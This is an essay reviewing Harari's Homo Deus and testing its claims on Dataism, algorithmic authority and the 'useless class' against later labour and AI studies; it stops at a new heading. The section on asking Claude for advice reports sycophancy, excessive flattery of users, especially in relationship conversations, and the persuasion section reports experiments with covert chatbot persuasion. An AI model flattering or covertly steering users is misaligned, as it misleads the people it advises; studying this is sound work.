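# Harari's Homo Deus: Dataism, the useless class and the upgraded elite

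## The book, its argument in outline and its reception

In *Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari considers what advances in biotechnology and artificial intelligence could do to human beings and to the political ideas that put them at the centre. Harari trained as a medieval and military historian and teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He made his name with *Sapiens: A Brief History of Humankind*, a history of the species that ends by suggesting its successors may be godlike, and *Homo Deus* continues from there. It came out in Hebrew in 2015 as *The History of Tomorrow*, in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017. Harari wrote it years before the public had chatbots based on large language models.

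The book has a long opening chapter, "The New Human Agenda", followed by three parts. In "Homo Sapiens Conquers the World" Harari asks how humans came to dominate other animals. He credits their ability to cooperate flexibly in very large numbers, rather than a soul or inner spark. "Homo Sapiens Gives Meaning to the World" covers the shared stories that make such cooperation possible (gods, money, nations, companies) and how humanism became the leading one. In "Homo Sapiens Loses Control" he argues that the life sciences and computing are now undermining humanism. He ends with two creeds that might replace it: techno-humanism, which would keep humans at the centre by upgrading them, and Dataism, which ranks everything by what it adds to data processing.

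### The new human agenda

Harari writes that famine, plague and war headed every society's list of problems for thousands of years. He argues that in the last few decades they have turned from uncontrollable forces of nature into manageable challenges, though he does not say that they have ended. He bases this on mortality figures. In 2010, famine and malnutrition killed about 1 million people, while obesity killed about 3 million. Of the 56 million people who died in 2012, human violence killed 620,000, including 120,000 in war, and diabetes killed 1.5 million. Violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in ancient agricultural societies, 5 per cent in the twentieth century and about 1 per cent in the early twenty-first.

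Harari expects humanity to move on to immortality, happiness and godlike power, because people who get what they want tend to want more. Medicine already treats each cause of death as a technical fault, and old age is a collection of such faults, so he sees no point at which researchers would stop. In 2013 Google founded Calico, a company with the stated mission of solving death. Happiness needs a separate project because prosperity has not brought it. Average real income in Japan rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet the Japanese of the 1990s were about as satisfied as those of the 1950s. Harari concludes that people will try to change their biochemistry directly. The third aim, divinity, means the power to redesign bodies and minds and to create new forms of life.

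Harari predicts that people will attempt all this. He is much less confident that they will succeed, and considers hopes of eternal youth in this century premature. He points out that modern medicine has saved people from early death but has not added a single year to the natural human lifespan. He also names another central project, protecting the planet from human power. Richard Slaughter, a futures researcher who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in 2017, noted that Harari says little more about it.

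### Liberal humanism and how it might end

Harari thinks that liberal humanism is at risk. This is the view that human feelings and free choices are the highest authority in politics, markets, ethics and art. In a talk in New York, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he contrasted it with the view in medieval Europe, where the highest authority was God, by way of the Bible or a priest. Over the last two or three centuries, the individual took God's place. Voters now decide who should govern according to what they think and feel, and customers decide whether a car is any good by choosing whether to buy it. Medieval Christians considered homosexuality a sin because God had said so, whereas a humanist asks how the two men involved feel about it and whether they harm anybody. A professor of economics or physics will say that the main purpose of teaching is to get students to think for themselves.

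Harari calls humanism a religion and treats its liberal form as the victor over its socialist and evolutionary forms. He writes that liberal humanism had no serious alternative as of 2016. The New Statesman's reviewer found this "dated and weirdly surreal" at a time when anti-liberal movements were growing in Europe and the United States and Russia and China were competing militarily with the West.

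In the scenario that follows, authority moves a second time, from human feelings to data, because people find that algorithms choose better than they do. The algorithms need only choose better than the average person. Machines meanwhile take over most work and most soldiering, so governments lose their reason to invest in the health and schooling of the masses, who become a "useless class" without economic, military or political weight. A small elite upgrades itself with bioengineering and brain–computer interfaces. Eventually the elite may lose control too. When a member of the Carnegie audience asked who would command the algorithms, Harari answered that humans probably would in the short term, but that the algorithms might in time grow too sophisticated for any human to understand. These developments depend on one another less than a summary suggests, since he said in the same talk that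 extreme inequality could arrive without bioengineering.

### Possibilities or forecasts

Harari closed the talk by saying that he had described possibilities, and that people could still do something about the ones they disliked. His example was a night photograph of East Asia, in which South Korea glows and North Korea is black. The two countries have the same technology and the same history up to their division, and they made different choices. He gives a similar caveat in the book, where he calls his predictions "an invitation to change the future". His reason is that people who learn about a trend change their behaviour, which makes the future harder to predict.

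Several reviewers thought that Harari went back on this caveat in practice. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly observed that he disclaims prophecy and then "builds a strong case for a very specific outcome". In *A Big History of the Future*, published in the Sydney Review of Books, the historian Ian Hesketh called the suggestion that readers might prevent the scenario half-hearted. The American writer David Berlinski, in Inference (2018), asked what it could mean for an author who regards free will as an illusion to invite readers to change anything. Berlinski's complaint is the weakest of the three, since a warning can change what people do whether or not they have free will. The other two are fair. At the Carnegie Council, Harari called it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* as we know it will disappear within a century or two, and he said he would stand behind the prediction that AI will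 fundamentally change the job market. He also says very little about how humans might keep their authority, though he explains at length how they might lose it. *The New York Times* ran Siddhartha Mukherjee's review in March 2017 under the headline "The Future of Humans? One Forecaster Calls for Obsolescence".

### Are famine, plague and war under control?

The opening claim is the easiest part of the book to check because it concerns the past and present. Berlinski first objects to how Harari measures violence. About six million of Poland's 35 million people died in the Second World War, or 17 per cent, but those deaths were only about 0.2 per cent of the world's 2.3 billion people. He asks whether the horror would have been smaller if more people had been living in South America, and concludes that the decline in violence is mostly a by-product of population growth. Harari's own ratio divides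 violent deaths by all deaths, not by population, but it has the same weakness, because a larger world population has more deaths of every kind.

Berlinski is right that the ratio is useless as a measure of how terrible a century was. Harari mostly uses it to show what an average person is likely to die of, and a share of all deaths is the correct figure for that. But violence is concentrated in particular places and times, so a global average hides the risk faced by people in, for example, Poland in 1942.

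Berlinski lists several famines. Between 15 and 40 million Chinese starved from 1959 to 1961. The North Korean famine of the 1990s killed somewhere between 300,000 and 3.5 million people, and almost four million starved in the Second Congo War between 1998 and 2004. In 2017 the United Nations warned that some 20 million people were at risk in Nigeria, Somalia, Yemen and South Sudan. Harari had anticipated part of this objection, writing that natural famines no longer exist, only political ones, and that if people starve in Syria or Sudan it is because some politician wants them to. Berlinski answers that what causes a famine is a separate question from whether it exists. Most of the deaths on his list occurred before 1962, earlier than the "last few decades" Harari has in mind, but those in North Korea and Congo fall within that period.

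More recent figures partly support each of them. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counted about 160,000 deaths in organised violence in 2024, and 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. The deaths were still well below 1 per cent of the world's total, so the comparison with diabetes holds, but Harari's statement that wars are disappearing now looks wrong. The UN's food agencies estimated that 673 million people, 8.2 per cent of humanity, went hungry in 2024. The share had fallen slightly for two years but was still above its pre-pandemic level.

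The book's claim about epidemics has held up worst. "The era when humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics is probably over," Harari wrote, adding that major epidemics would probably endanger humankind only if humans created them "in the service of some ruthless ideology". The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan quoted the passage in her 2022 Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*. By then the official Covid-19 death toll had passed 6 million, and some estimates of the true number were 12 to 22 million. She wrote that no ruthless ideology had made the virus, whether it came from the wild or from a laboratory.

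Harari has defended his claim that humanity has reined in plagues. In *Homo Deus author Yuval Harari shares pandemic lessons from past*, an interview for the *South China Morning Post*, Linda Lew asked him during the pandemic whether he still believed it. He said that humanity had the power to rein in plagues, though not always the wisdom. Medieval Europeans never learned what caused the Black Death, he said, whereas scientists took two weeks to identify the coronavirus and sequence its genome. He also quoted his own book, which had allowed that a new outbreak might kill millions but said that people would then see it as "an inexcusable human failure" rather than a natural calamity. He made the same argument in an essay on the first year of Covid, excerpted in The Philippine Star's *Lessons from the COVID year* (2021), where he wrote that science had made epidemics manageable and blamed the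 deaths on bad political decisions.

The quotation is accurate, and it is a real defence against the charge that Harari thought pandemics impossible. It does not excuse the sentence about ruthless ideology, which was a prediction and was wrong. But if every epidemic that gets out of hand counts as a political failure, no death toll could show that plague is not under control, and "manageable" means only that somebody could in principle have managed it.

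The damage to the rest of the argument is limited. Harari needs the claim for his historical story, in which the old problems recede and immortality, happiness and divinity take their place, but his reasoning about algorithms and useless workers could hold even in a world with plenty of war and disease.

### Reviewers, followers and fact-checkers

Reviewers liked the book's range but also distrusted the book because of it. John Thornhill (2016), in his *Financial Times* review *Planet of the apps*, found it thrilling to watch Harari "trample so freely across so many disciplines", but expected specialists to object to how he treated theirs. David Runciman, in *The Guardian*, praised the book's originality and style. The reviewer in *Prospect* (2016) called it "at once insightful and exasperating".

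Jennifer Senior (2017), in The New York Times, was more specific about what Harari's speed leaves out, warning that an argument can look seamless "and still contain lots of dropped stitches". Harari announces, for instance, that the free individual is a fiction. Psychologists and neuroscientists such as Daniel Wegner and Michael Gazzaniga have written far more careful books on that question alone, and other scholars, including Daniel Dennett, have disputed their arguments. Harari covers little of this dispute in *Homo Deus*.

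Reviewers also disagreed about his tone. Runciman thought that Harari cared about the fate of animals but wrote about the prospects of humans with "lofty insouciance". Hesketh rather enjoyed this indifference, given how humans have treated other species. Slaughter objected to what he saw as a near-total absence of sociology. In his reading, Harari attributes change to technical progress, gives people almost no agency, and ignores more than a century of work on how societies can anticipate and steer change. He called the book an "ill-grounded provocation", useful mainly for shaking readers out of complacency. This objection matters for Harari's scenario because a parliament, union or court might resist at almost every step, and Harari seldom considers what would happen if one did.

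Critics also question the book's accuracy. Hesketh complains that Harari presents his own interpretations as settled science, with phrases like "according to the life sciences". Much of the book depends on the claim that organisms are algorithms, which Hesketh considers Harari's own view and not a finding of biology. Narayanan checked the footnote to Harari's claim that Dataism has already conquered most of the scientific establishment, and found that it cites four books, three of them by non-scientists. The outright factual errors she lists, such as chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, which live in other parts of Africa, come from *Sapiens*. They are a reason to read *Homo Deus* warily, but they do not show that its argument fails.

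Narayanan quotes Steven Gunn, who supervised Harari's doctorate at Oxford, as telling *The New Yorker* in 2020 that Harari got past the experts by asking "questions so large" that nobody could say which bit was wrong. Gunn was speaking of *Sapiens*, and his remark only partly fits the sequel. Nobody is an expert on the next century, but in 2016 an epidemiologist could have challenged the pages on epidemics.

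None of this slowed his rise. Mark Zuckerberg chose *Sapiens* for his online book club, Bill Gates named it among ten books he would take to a desert island, and Barack Obama recommended it on television. A later profile in *The Atlantic*, *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari*, put sales of *Sapiens* above 25 million and called him Silicon Valley's favourite guru in its subtitle. Narayanan thinks the affection is no accident, and accuses him of giving companies that profit from surveillance a free pass. That accusation is too strong, because a week after visiting Facebook in February 2017, Harari told the Carnegie Council audience that the company could decide an American election if it wanted to, and that its users were trading away the most valuable thing in the world for "funny cat videos". Her better point is that even when Harari gives warnings like this one, he assumes the algorithms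 work as well as their owners say.

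## Algorithms that know people better than they know themselves, and the Dataist creed

Harari (2017) gives a three-step argument for expecting so much of algorithms in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from *Homo Deus* that TED published. First, organisms are algorithms. Every animal, including *Homo sapiens*, is a collection of step-by-step procedures that natural selection has shaped over millions of years. Second, a calculation does not depend on the material that performs it. Two beads plus two beads make four whether the abacus is wood, iron or plastic. Third, there is therefore no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never match or surpass.

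Harari illustrates the first step of the argument with a baboon that sees bananas on a tree and a lion nearby. The baboon has to weigh how far away the bananas and the lion are, how fast the lion runs, whether it looks asleep, and how hungry the baboon itself is. Instead of doing sums, the baboon feels afraid or bold, and for Harari that feeling is the result of the calculation.

The conclusion only rules out a permanent barrier and doesn't say when computers will catch up. On timing, Harari relies on past claims that computers would "for ever" be unable to do something, which proved wrong within a decade or two. Face recognition was once a favourite example of something babies do easily and computers cannot do at all. He expects computers to become capable of art too, because he regards it as the work of organic algorithms that recognise mathematical patterns.

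Harari then separates intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain and joy. In mammals the two go together, because mammals solve many of their problems by feeling. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything, so Harari calls it a non-conscious algorithm. Armies and companies mostly want their problems solved, so he expects them to accept intelligence without consciousness.

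### How authority would move

Harari uses book buying to explain how people come to obey such machines. A good humanist flips through a few books in a shop and buys the one that feels right. In his Carnegie Council talk, he described how Amazon could replace this way of choosing. It already recommends books by comparing a customer with millions of others, and its reading device, the Kindle, records which pages people read slowly or quickly and where they give up. With face recognition, Amazon would also know when they laugh, cry or get bored. The last stage, which in 2017 he thought was probably five to ten years away, is a sensor on or inside the body that tracks blood pressure, heart rate, sugar level and brain activity. Amazon would then know the emotional effect of every sentence. It would keep all this information even after readers had forgotten most of *War and Peace*, and could go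 on to advise them on what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for.

Harari argues that people make terrible decisions about degrees and marriages, so they will start trusting an algorithm's advice once it is better than their own judgment. His evidence is Google Maps. Drivers who follow their gut at a junction end up in a traffic jam, and next time they follow the phone. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, an interview about the book, he predicted that health would be the deciding factor, because people will let a company or a government monitor their bodies around the clock if that means the first cancer cell is noticed.

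Maps are a favourable example, though, because drivers want to arrive quickly and find out within the hour whether the phone was right. People who take advice on a marriage may wait ten years to find out, never see how the alternative would have gone, and may want different things by then, so they cannot build trust by checking the advice repeatedly. Harari partly concedes this in the Noema interview, saying that the supreme authority of algorithms may turn out to be "just a myth" that people believe anyway. He also describes banks and employers that turn applicants down on an algorithm's recommendation without knowing the reason for it. In these cases, authority has shifted to the algorithm whether or not the applicant trusts it.

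### The Dataist creed

The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks coined the word "data-ism" in February 2013, calling it "the rising philosophy of the day". He used it for the fairly modest idea that data can correct people's biases and reveal unnoticed patterns in behaviour. Harari expanded it into a theory of everything without acknowledging Brooks, an omission Narayanan complains about in *Current Affairs*. Harari's Dataists hold that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing is worth whatever it contributes to data processing. On this view, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a stock-exchange bubble and the flu virus are all patterns of dataflow that scientists can study with the same tools.

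Harari calls Dataism a religion because he defines religion by its function, as any story that gives human laws and values an authority above human beings, with or without a god. Dataism's supreme value is the flow of information, so believers have a duty to connect themselves to more and more media and to connect everything else, including people who would rather stay off the network.

Dataists interpret history as the development of a single data-processing system, humanity, in which individual people are the chips. The system improves with more processors, more variety among them, more connections between them, or freer movement of data along those connections. Farming and cities added processors, and writing and money connected them. In the Dataist account, capitalism beat Soviet communism because millions of buyers and sellers process information better than one planning office, not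 because capitalism was morally better.

In the Dataist view, *Homo sapiens* is "an obsolete algorithm". If humans are superior to chickens only because they absorb more data and process it with better algorithms, then a machine that absorbs even more data and processes it even better is superior to humans in the same way.

Harari describes this creed without endorsing it. "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good," he told Noema. Berlinski calls him an apostle of Dataism in Inference, but admits in a footnote that Harari is careful not to count himself among the believers. Narayanan also recognizes that Harari keeps his distance, but thinks he cheats when he claims that most of the scientific establishment has already converted, because this presents a creed as a finding. Her criticism is fair, since Harari supports the claim with only a thin footnote.

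Harari raises his own doubts at the end of the book, where he asks whether organisms really are just algorithms and whether intelligence is worth more than consciousness. These are good questions, but he has just spent several chapters on human obsolescence assuming that organisms are just algorithms.

### Are organisms algorithms?

Berlinski disputes the first step using the example of feelings. Harari writes that life scientists have shown emotions to be biochemical algorithms. Berlinski replies that an algorithm can move from one machine to another, whereas nobody else can feel the pain in his stubbed toe. He adds that an algorithm can exist without ever running, but an emotion can't exist unless someone feels it.

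The stubbed toe argument is weak, because two computers with the same program also run it separately, and neither run can move to the other machine. Two people with stubbed toes likewise have two pains of the same kind. The other argument is better, because it suggests that an emotion is more like the running of a program than the program itself. Harari's wording is therefore wrong, but he could change it and keep most of his case.

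Consciousness is harder for Harari to explain. If organisms are nothing but algorithms, and the material they run on makes no difference, a machine with the right algorithms ought to feel something. Yet Harari imagines machines that outperform people at everything and feel nothing. Berlinski suggests that consciousness may not be algorithmic, in which case animals are more than assemblages of algorithms. Harari could claim only that human problem-solving is algorithmic. That would still support his predictions about work and advice, but not the Dataist verdict on humans, which requires consciousness to have no value in itself.

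Berlinski also mentions an argument for a permanent limit on what machines can do. The logician Kurt Gödel reasoned that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's work to argue that minds do surpass machines. Berlinski admits he does not know whether they are right. Gödel's own conclusion leaves both options open, so Harari's critics cannot use it as proof of such a limit.

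Some of Berlinski's doubts have aged badly. In 2018 he wrote that a general learning algorithm, one that could apply its intelligence across subjects as a three-year-old does, was "not even in sight", and that there was no hope of one without a theory of human or animal behaviour. Large language models now write software, argue about politics and advise on marriages, and the AI company Anthropic built one of them, Claude, without such a theory. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the next day, using software that checks every step.

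But a proof by a language model does not resolve Berlinski's doubt about the brain. He points out that nobody can say how neurons carry out even simple addition, and a machine can overtake people at mathematics without working the way they do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore supports Harari's third step but has no bearing on his first.

Narayanan objects that behaviour comes from a body acting in a world that it keeps altering, as a beaver does when it dams a stream. She concludes that algorithms can hardly predict whom people will love or how well they will do in a job. Her description of living things is fair, but it only gives a reason to expect errors, and experiments are needed to measure how large they are.

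### Testing "better than they know themselves"

Harari relied on a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. In it, 86,220 Facebook users completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, and a statistical model guessed their scores from the pages they had liked. With 10 likes, the model came closer to people's own answers than a colleague did. It needed 70 likes to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

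But the study measured accuracy by agreement with people's own answers about themselves, so no model could score higher than the people themselves. Scores from likes did predict a few outcomes, such as substance use, better than the questionnaire scores did. That finding is closer to Harari's claim, although nobody had asked the volunteers to predict those outcomes.

Language models allow a more direct comparison. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model, which tried to answer a long social survey as each person would. About 69 per cent of its answers matched the person's own. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their answers, so the model did roughly 85 per cent as well as they did. Tianyi Peng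 and colleagues had less success in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built simulated "twins" from people's earlier answers and ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's response and the twin's averaged only about 0.2.

So algorithms do not yet predict people's opinions better than the people themselves do. Harari's claim may hold up better for behaviour, which people forecast badly. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale. Some 83 per cent expected to, but only 43 per cent did. An algorithm that reliably made such forecasts better than people do would support Harari, but neither simulation study compared the machine's predictions with people's own forecasts of their behaviour.

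### Persuasion

Harari told the Carnegie Council that Facebook could decide an American election. He assumed that the company would find 100,000 undecided people in Pennsylvania and work out what to tell each of them. The personal tailoring is the weak part of this argument. Argyle (2025) found that AI messages tailored to the recipient were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Back-and-forth conversation also added little in that study, although in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) a chat with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 per cent more than a written message.

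Chatbots can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. AI moved people's views 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

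The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI didn't need the intimate knowledge of each reader that Harari imagined Amazon collecting. Its effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

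Slow, hidden influence is closer to what worries Harari, but it changed opinions much less than open persuasion did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation, after eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, shifted it by 21 points. People seldom seek out conversations meant to persuade them, which may be why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments.

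### Asking the machine what to do

Harari's other prediction, that people would bring their personal decisions to a machine, has held up better. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found that about 6 per cent of users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Health made up 27 per cent of these requests, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and money 11 per cent. People who ask for advice may not follow it, and the transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anybody's mind.

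In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for signs that users might be handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions, or picking up false beliefs. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate signs. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to a partner, sent them, and came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

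Users gave these conversations better ratings than average. This complicates Harari's expectation that authority will pass to algorithms because they choose better, since a chatbot can also win people over by agreeing with them. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

Narayanan instead attributes people's loss of autonomy to "surveillance capitalism," the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model in which companies record what people do online and use the records to steer them at a profit. She says Google invented the model and Facebook perfected it, so the loss follows from business decisions that people can fight. Anthropic's results give her some support, because how much a chatbot flatters its users is at least partly up to the company that makes it.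 After Anthropic trained a newer model on difficult relationship conversations, the model's rate of sycophancy on that subject was half its predecessor's, though the company cannot say how much of the drop came from that training. Harari explains better than Narayanan why people want to ask a chatbot for advice at all.

### From body sensors to words

Narayanan also doubts that the last stage of the Kindle example could work. An old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat faster, so no one can identify an emotion from a pulse without knowing the context. She cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that facial movements have no built-in emotional meaning either.

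Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came close to building Harari's device. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that received their heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations. Before the participants knew it was receiving this data, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

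The result is striking for such a small study, but it does not refute Narayanan. The researchers did not test whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. Only the chatbot with the data had instructions to guess the user's state and adapt its tone. It also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more certain.

Conversation has turned out to be an easier way to learn what people feel, because they simply type it. Harari has changed his emphasis accordingly. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, he argues that computers that master language can influence people by forming intimate relationships with them. The computers don't need feelings of their own, as long as people become attached to them. One of his examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that a chatbot was conscious and lost his job after saying so in public.

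Harari went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, saying that "everything made of words will be taken over by AI", including religion (The Christian Post, 2026). The technology writer Bernard Marr quotes him as arguing that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people. Harari now seems to place feelings on the human side, whereas *Homo Deus* described them as algorithms that a good enough sensor could read. In TubeScript's transcript of the talk, he recalls the old religious quarrel between the letter of the law and the spirit of love, and expects it to become a quarrel between AIs, "the new masters of words", and humans.

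Skill alone would not give AI the authority that the Davos claim predicts. A language model may well write a better judgment than a judge, but the judge's version sends somebody to prison because a state has given judges that power. AI would take over the law only if governments gave its words the same legal force.

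## The useless class: losing economic, military and political value

Harari's "useless class" consists of people who are unemployable, which is worse than being unemployed because they cannot expect to find work when the economy picks up. Machines do everything an employer might pay them to do, and do it better. Harari adds that they would contribute nothing to the "prosperity, power and glory of society". He means their value to an economy and a state, not their moral worth.

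He has never settled on how likely this is. In London in 2016 he called it "a distant possibility", according to Smith in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*. In his 2018 Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari wrote that a useless class might emerge by 2050.

Harari argues that a job uses only a small part of a person's abilities. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist works in a much narrower niche, and a machine only has to outperform them there. This argument hardly depends on whether organisms are algorithms. New jobs will appear, but they help only if humans do them better than machines. Many people will also be unable to retrain repeatedly. Harari told the Carnegie Council that twentieth-century workers moved from one low-skill job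 to another, from the farm to the car factory to the Walmart checkout. A 50-year-old cashier who has to become a software engineer faces a much bigger change. In the Atlantic essay he added that people may lack the mental stamina for it.

Harari calls the nineteenth and twentieth centuries the age of the masses. Even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools, hospitals and sewers for ordinary people, because they needed millions of healthy workers and soldiers. Once states no longer have that need, he expects the spending to stop and the masses to lose their political power. Exploited workers can strike but people without work can't, which is presumably why Harari considers irrelevance harder to fight than exploitation.

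### The 47 per cent estimate

Harari took his figures from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In Harari's account, telemarketers have a 99 per cent chance of losing their jobs to algorithms by 2033, paralegals 94 per cent and archaeologists 0.7 per cent.

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine measures of what each occupation requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70 per cent. Each score is the estimated probability that computers could technically do the work at some unspecified date, which Frey and Osborne put "perhaps"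 a decade or two away. Harari presented the scores as the odds that workers would lose their jobs by a specific date. He also wrote that archaeologists are safe partly because automating their work would bring little profit, but he did not consider whether the same might be true of waiters (94 per cent) or lifeguards (67 per cent).

Other economists got far lower figures by looking at what individual workers do. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), used a survey of workers' tasks and put 9 per cent of jobs in 21 countries at high risk. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, in *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2018), found 14 per cent at high risk in 32 countries, with another 32 per cent likely to change substantially. Both results count against Harari's claim about narrow niches, because people with the same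 job title do many different things, some of which are hard to automate. Cardiologists, his own example, were the second best-paid occupation in the United States in May 2025, averaging $454,940, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

The low estimates have a weakness too, because they kept Frey and Osborne's assumption that the need for creative and social skills would limit automation. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), Frey and Osborne concluded that language models had weakened both barriers, especially where people deal with each other remotely, and that face-to-face work remained safer. The estimates of 9 per cent and 47 per cent are therefore both out of date.

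### Telemarketers and paralegals

Telemarketing is near the top of Harari's list, and it has shrunk as he expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 258,060 telemarketers in the United States in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*) and 81,580 in May 2023. Arizona State University's careers page, *Telemarketers*, now gives about 61,560.

But about nine-tenths of that fall had happened by May 2023, only six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Bureau pools three years of surveys for each estimate, so most of the data behind the May 2023 figure predates ChatGPT, and language models cannot have caused much of the fall. Automatic diallers, foreign call centres and people no longer answering unknown numbers are more likely causes. Official projections in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still show 52,500 Americans in the job in 2034, a year after Harari's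 deadline.

Paralegals are a better test of language models because they work mostly with documents. There were 392,880 of them in the figures published in May 2026, according to *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary* on Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's data. The number working full time fell only slightly, from 388,000 in 2022 to 378,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* series. Mehta (2026) reports in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* that employment in legal services as a whole grew by about 20,800 in the year to April 2026. Harari's deadline is seven years away, but an occupation with a 94 per cent chance of disappearing by then should already be shrinking.

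### Who is losing work in 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000 that month (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with mass uselessness, but the rate counts only people who are looking for work. It would leave out people who had stopped looking because they thought they were unemployable, and graduates who stayed at university because nobody was hiring.

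A report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but comparing employment with a trend cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic.

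*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses data from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company, so a few bad years at exposed companies don't fully explain it.

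Other studies found smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and ruled out average effects on pay or hours above 1 per cent, though their data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), but they did find tentative signs that young people were starting exposed jobs about 14 per cent less often than in 2022. The most plausible reading is that AI has begun to make some professions harder to enter but has so far had little effect on most people already working in them.

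People most often proposed programming as a refuge from automation, but AI affected it early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped almost 20 per cent from its 2022 peak. The entry-level share of software jobs fell from 43 to 28 per cent, according to Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025). Harari deserves credit for telling the Carnegie audience in 2017 that there was "no guarantee" that humans would remain better at programming than computers, when much of the advice to young people was to learn to code.

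Harari was wrong about who would be in trouble first. His typical victims are cashiers and drivers who cannot move up to skilled work, but the clearest losses so far are among graduates. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal headline about Americans without degrees having one of their best job markets in years. Construction labourers (88 per cent on Harari's list) still number 1.1 million, and there are 670,090 carpenters (72 per cent). Graduates can at least move down to jobs that need no degree, losing money and pride but remaining employable.

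Harari worried most about poorer countries, which the American and Danish figures do not cover. He expected Sweden to tax its companies and look after its unemployed, but he did not expect the US government to tax Google and send the money to textile workers in Bangladesh.

### Comparative advantage and the ten-cent wage

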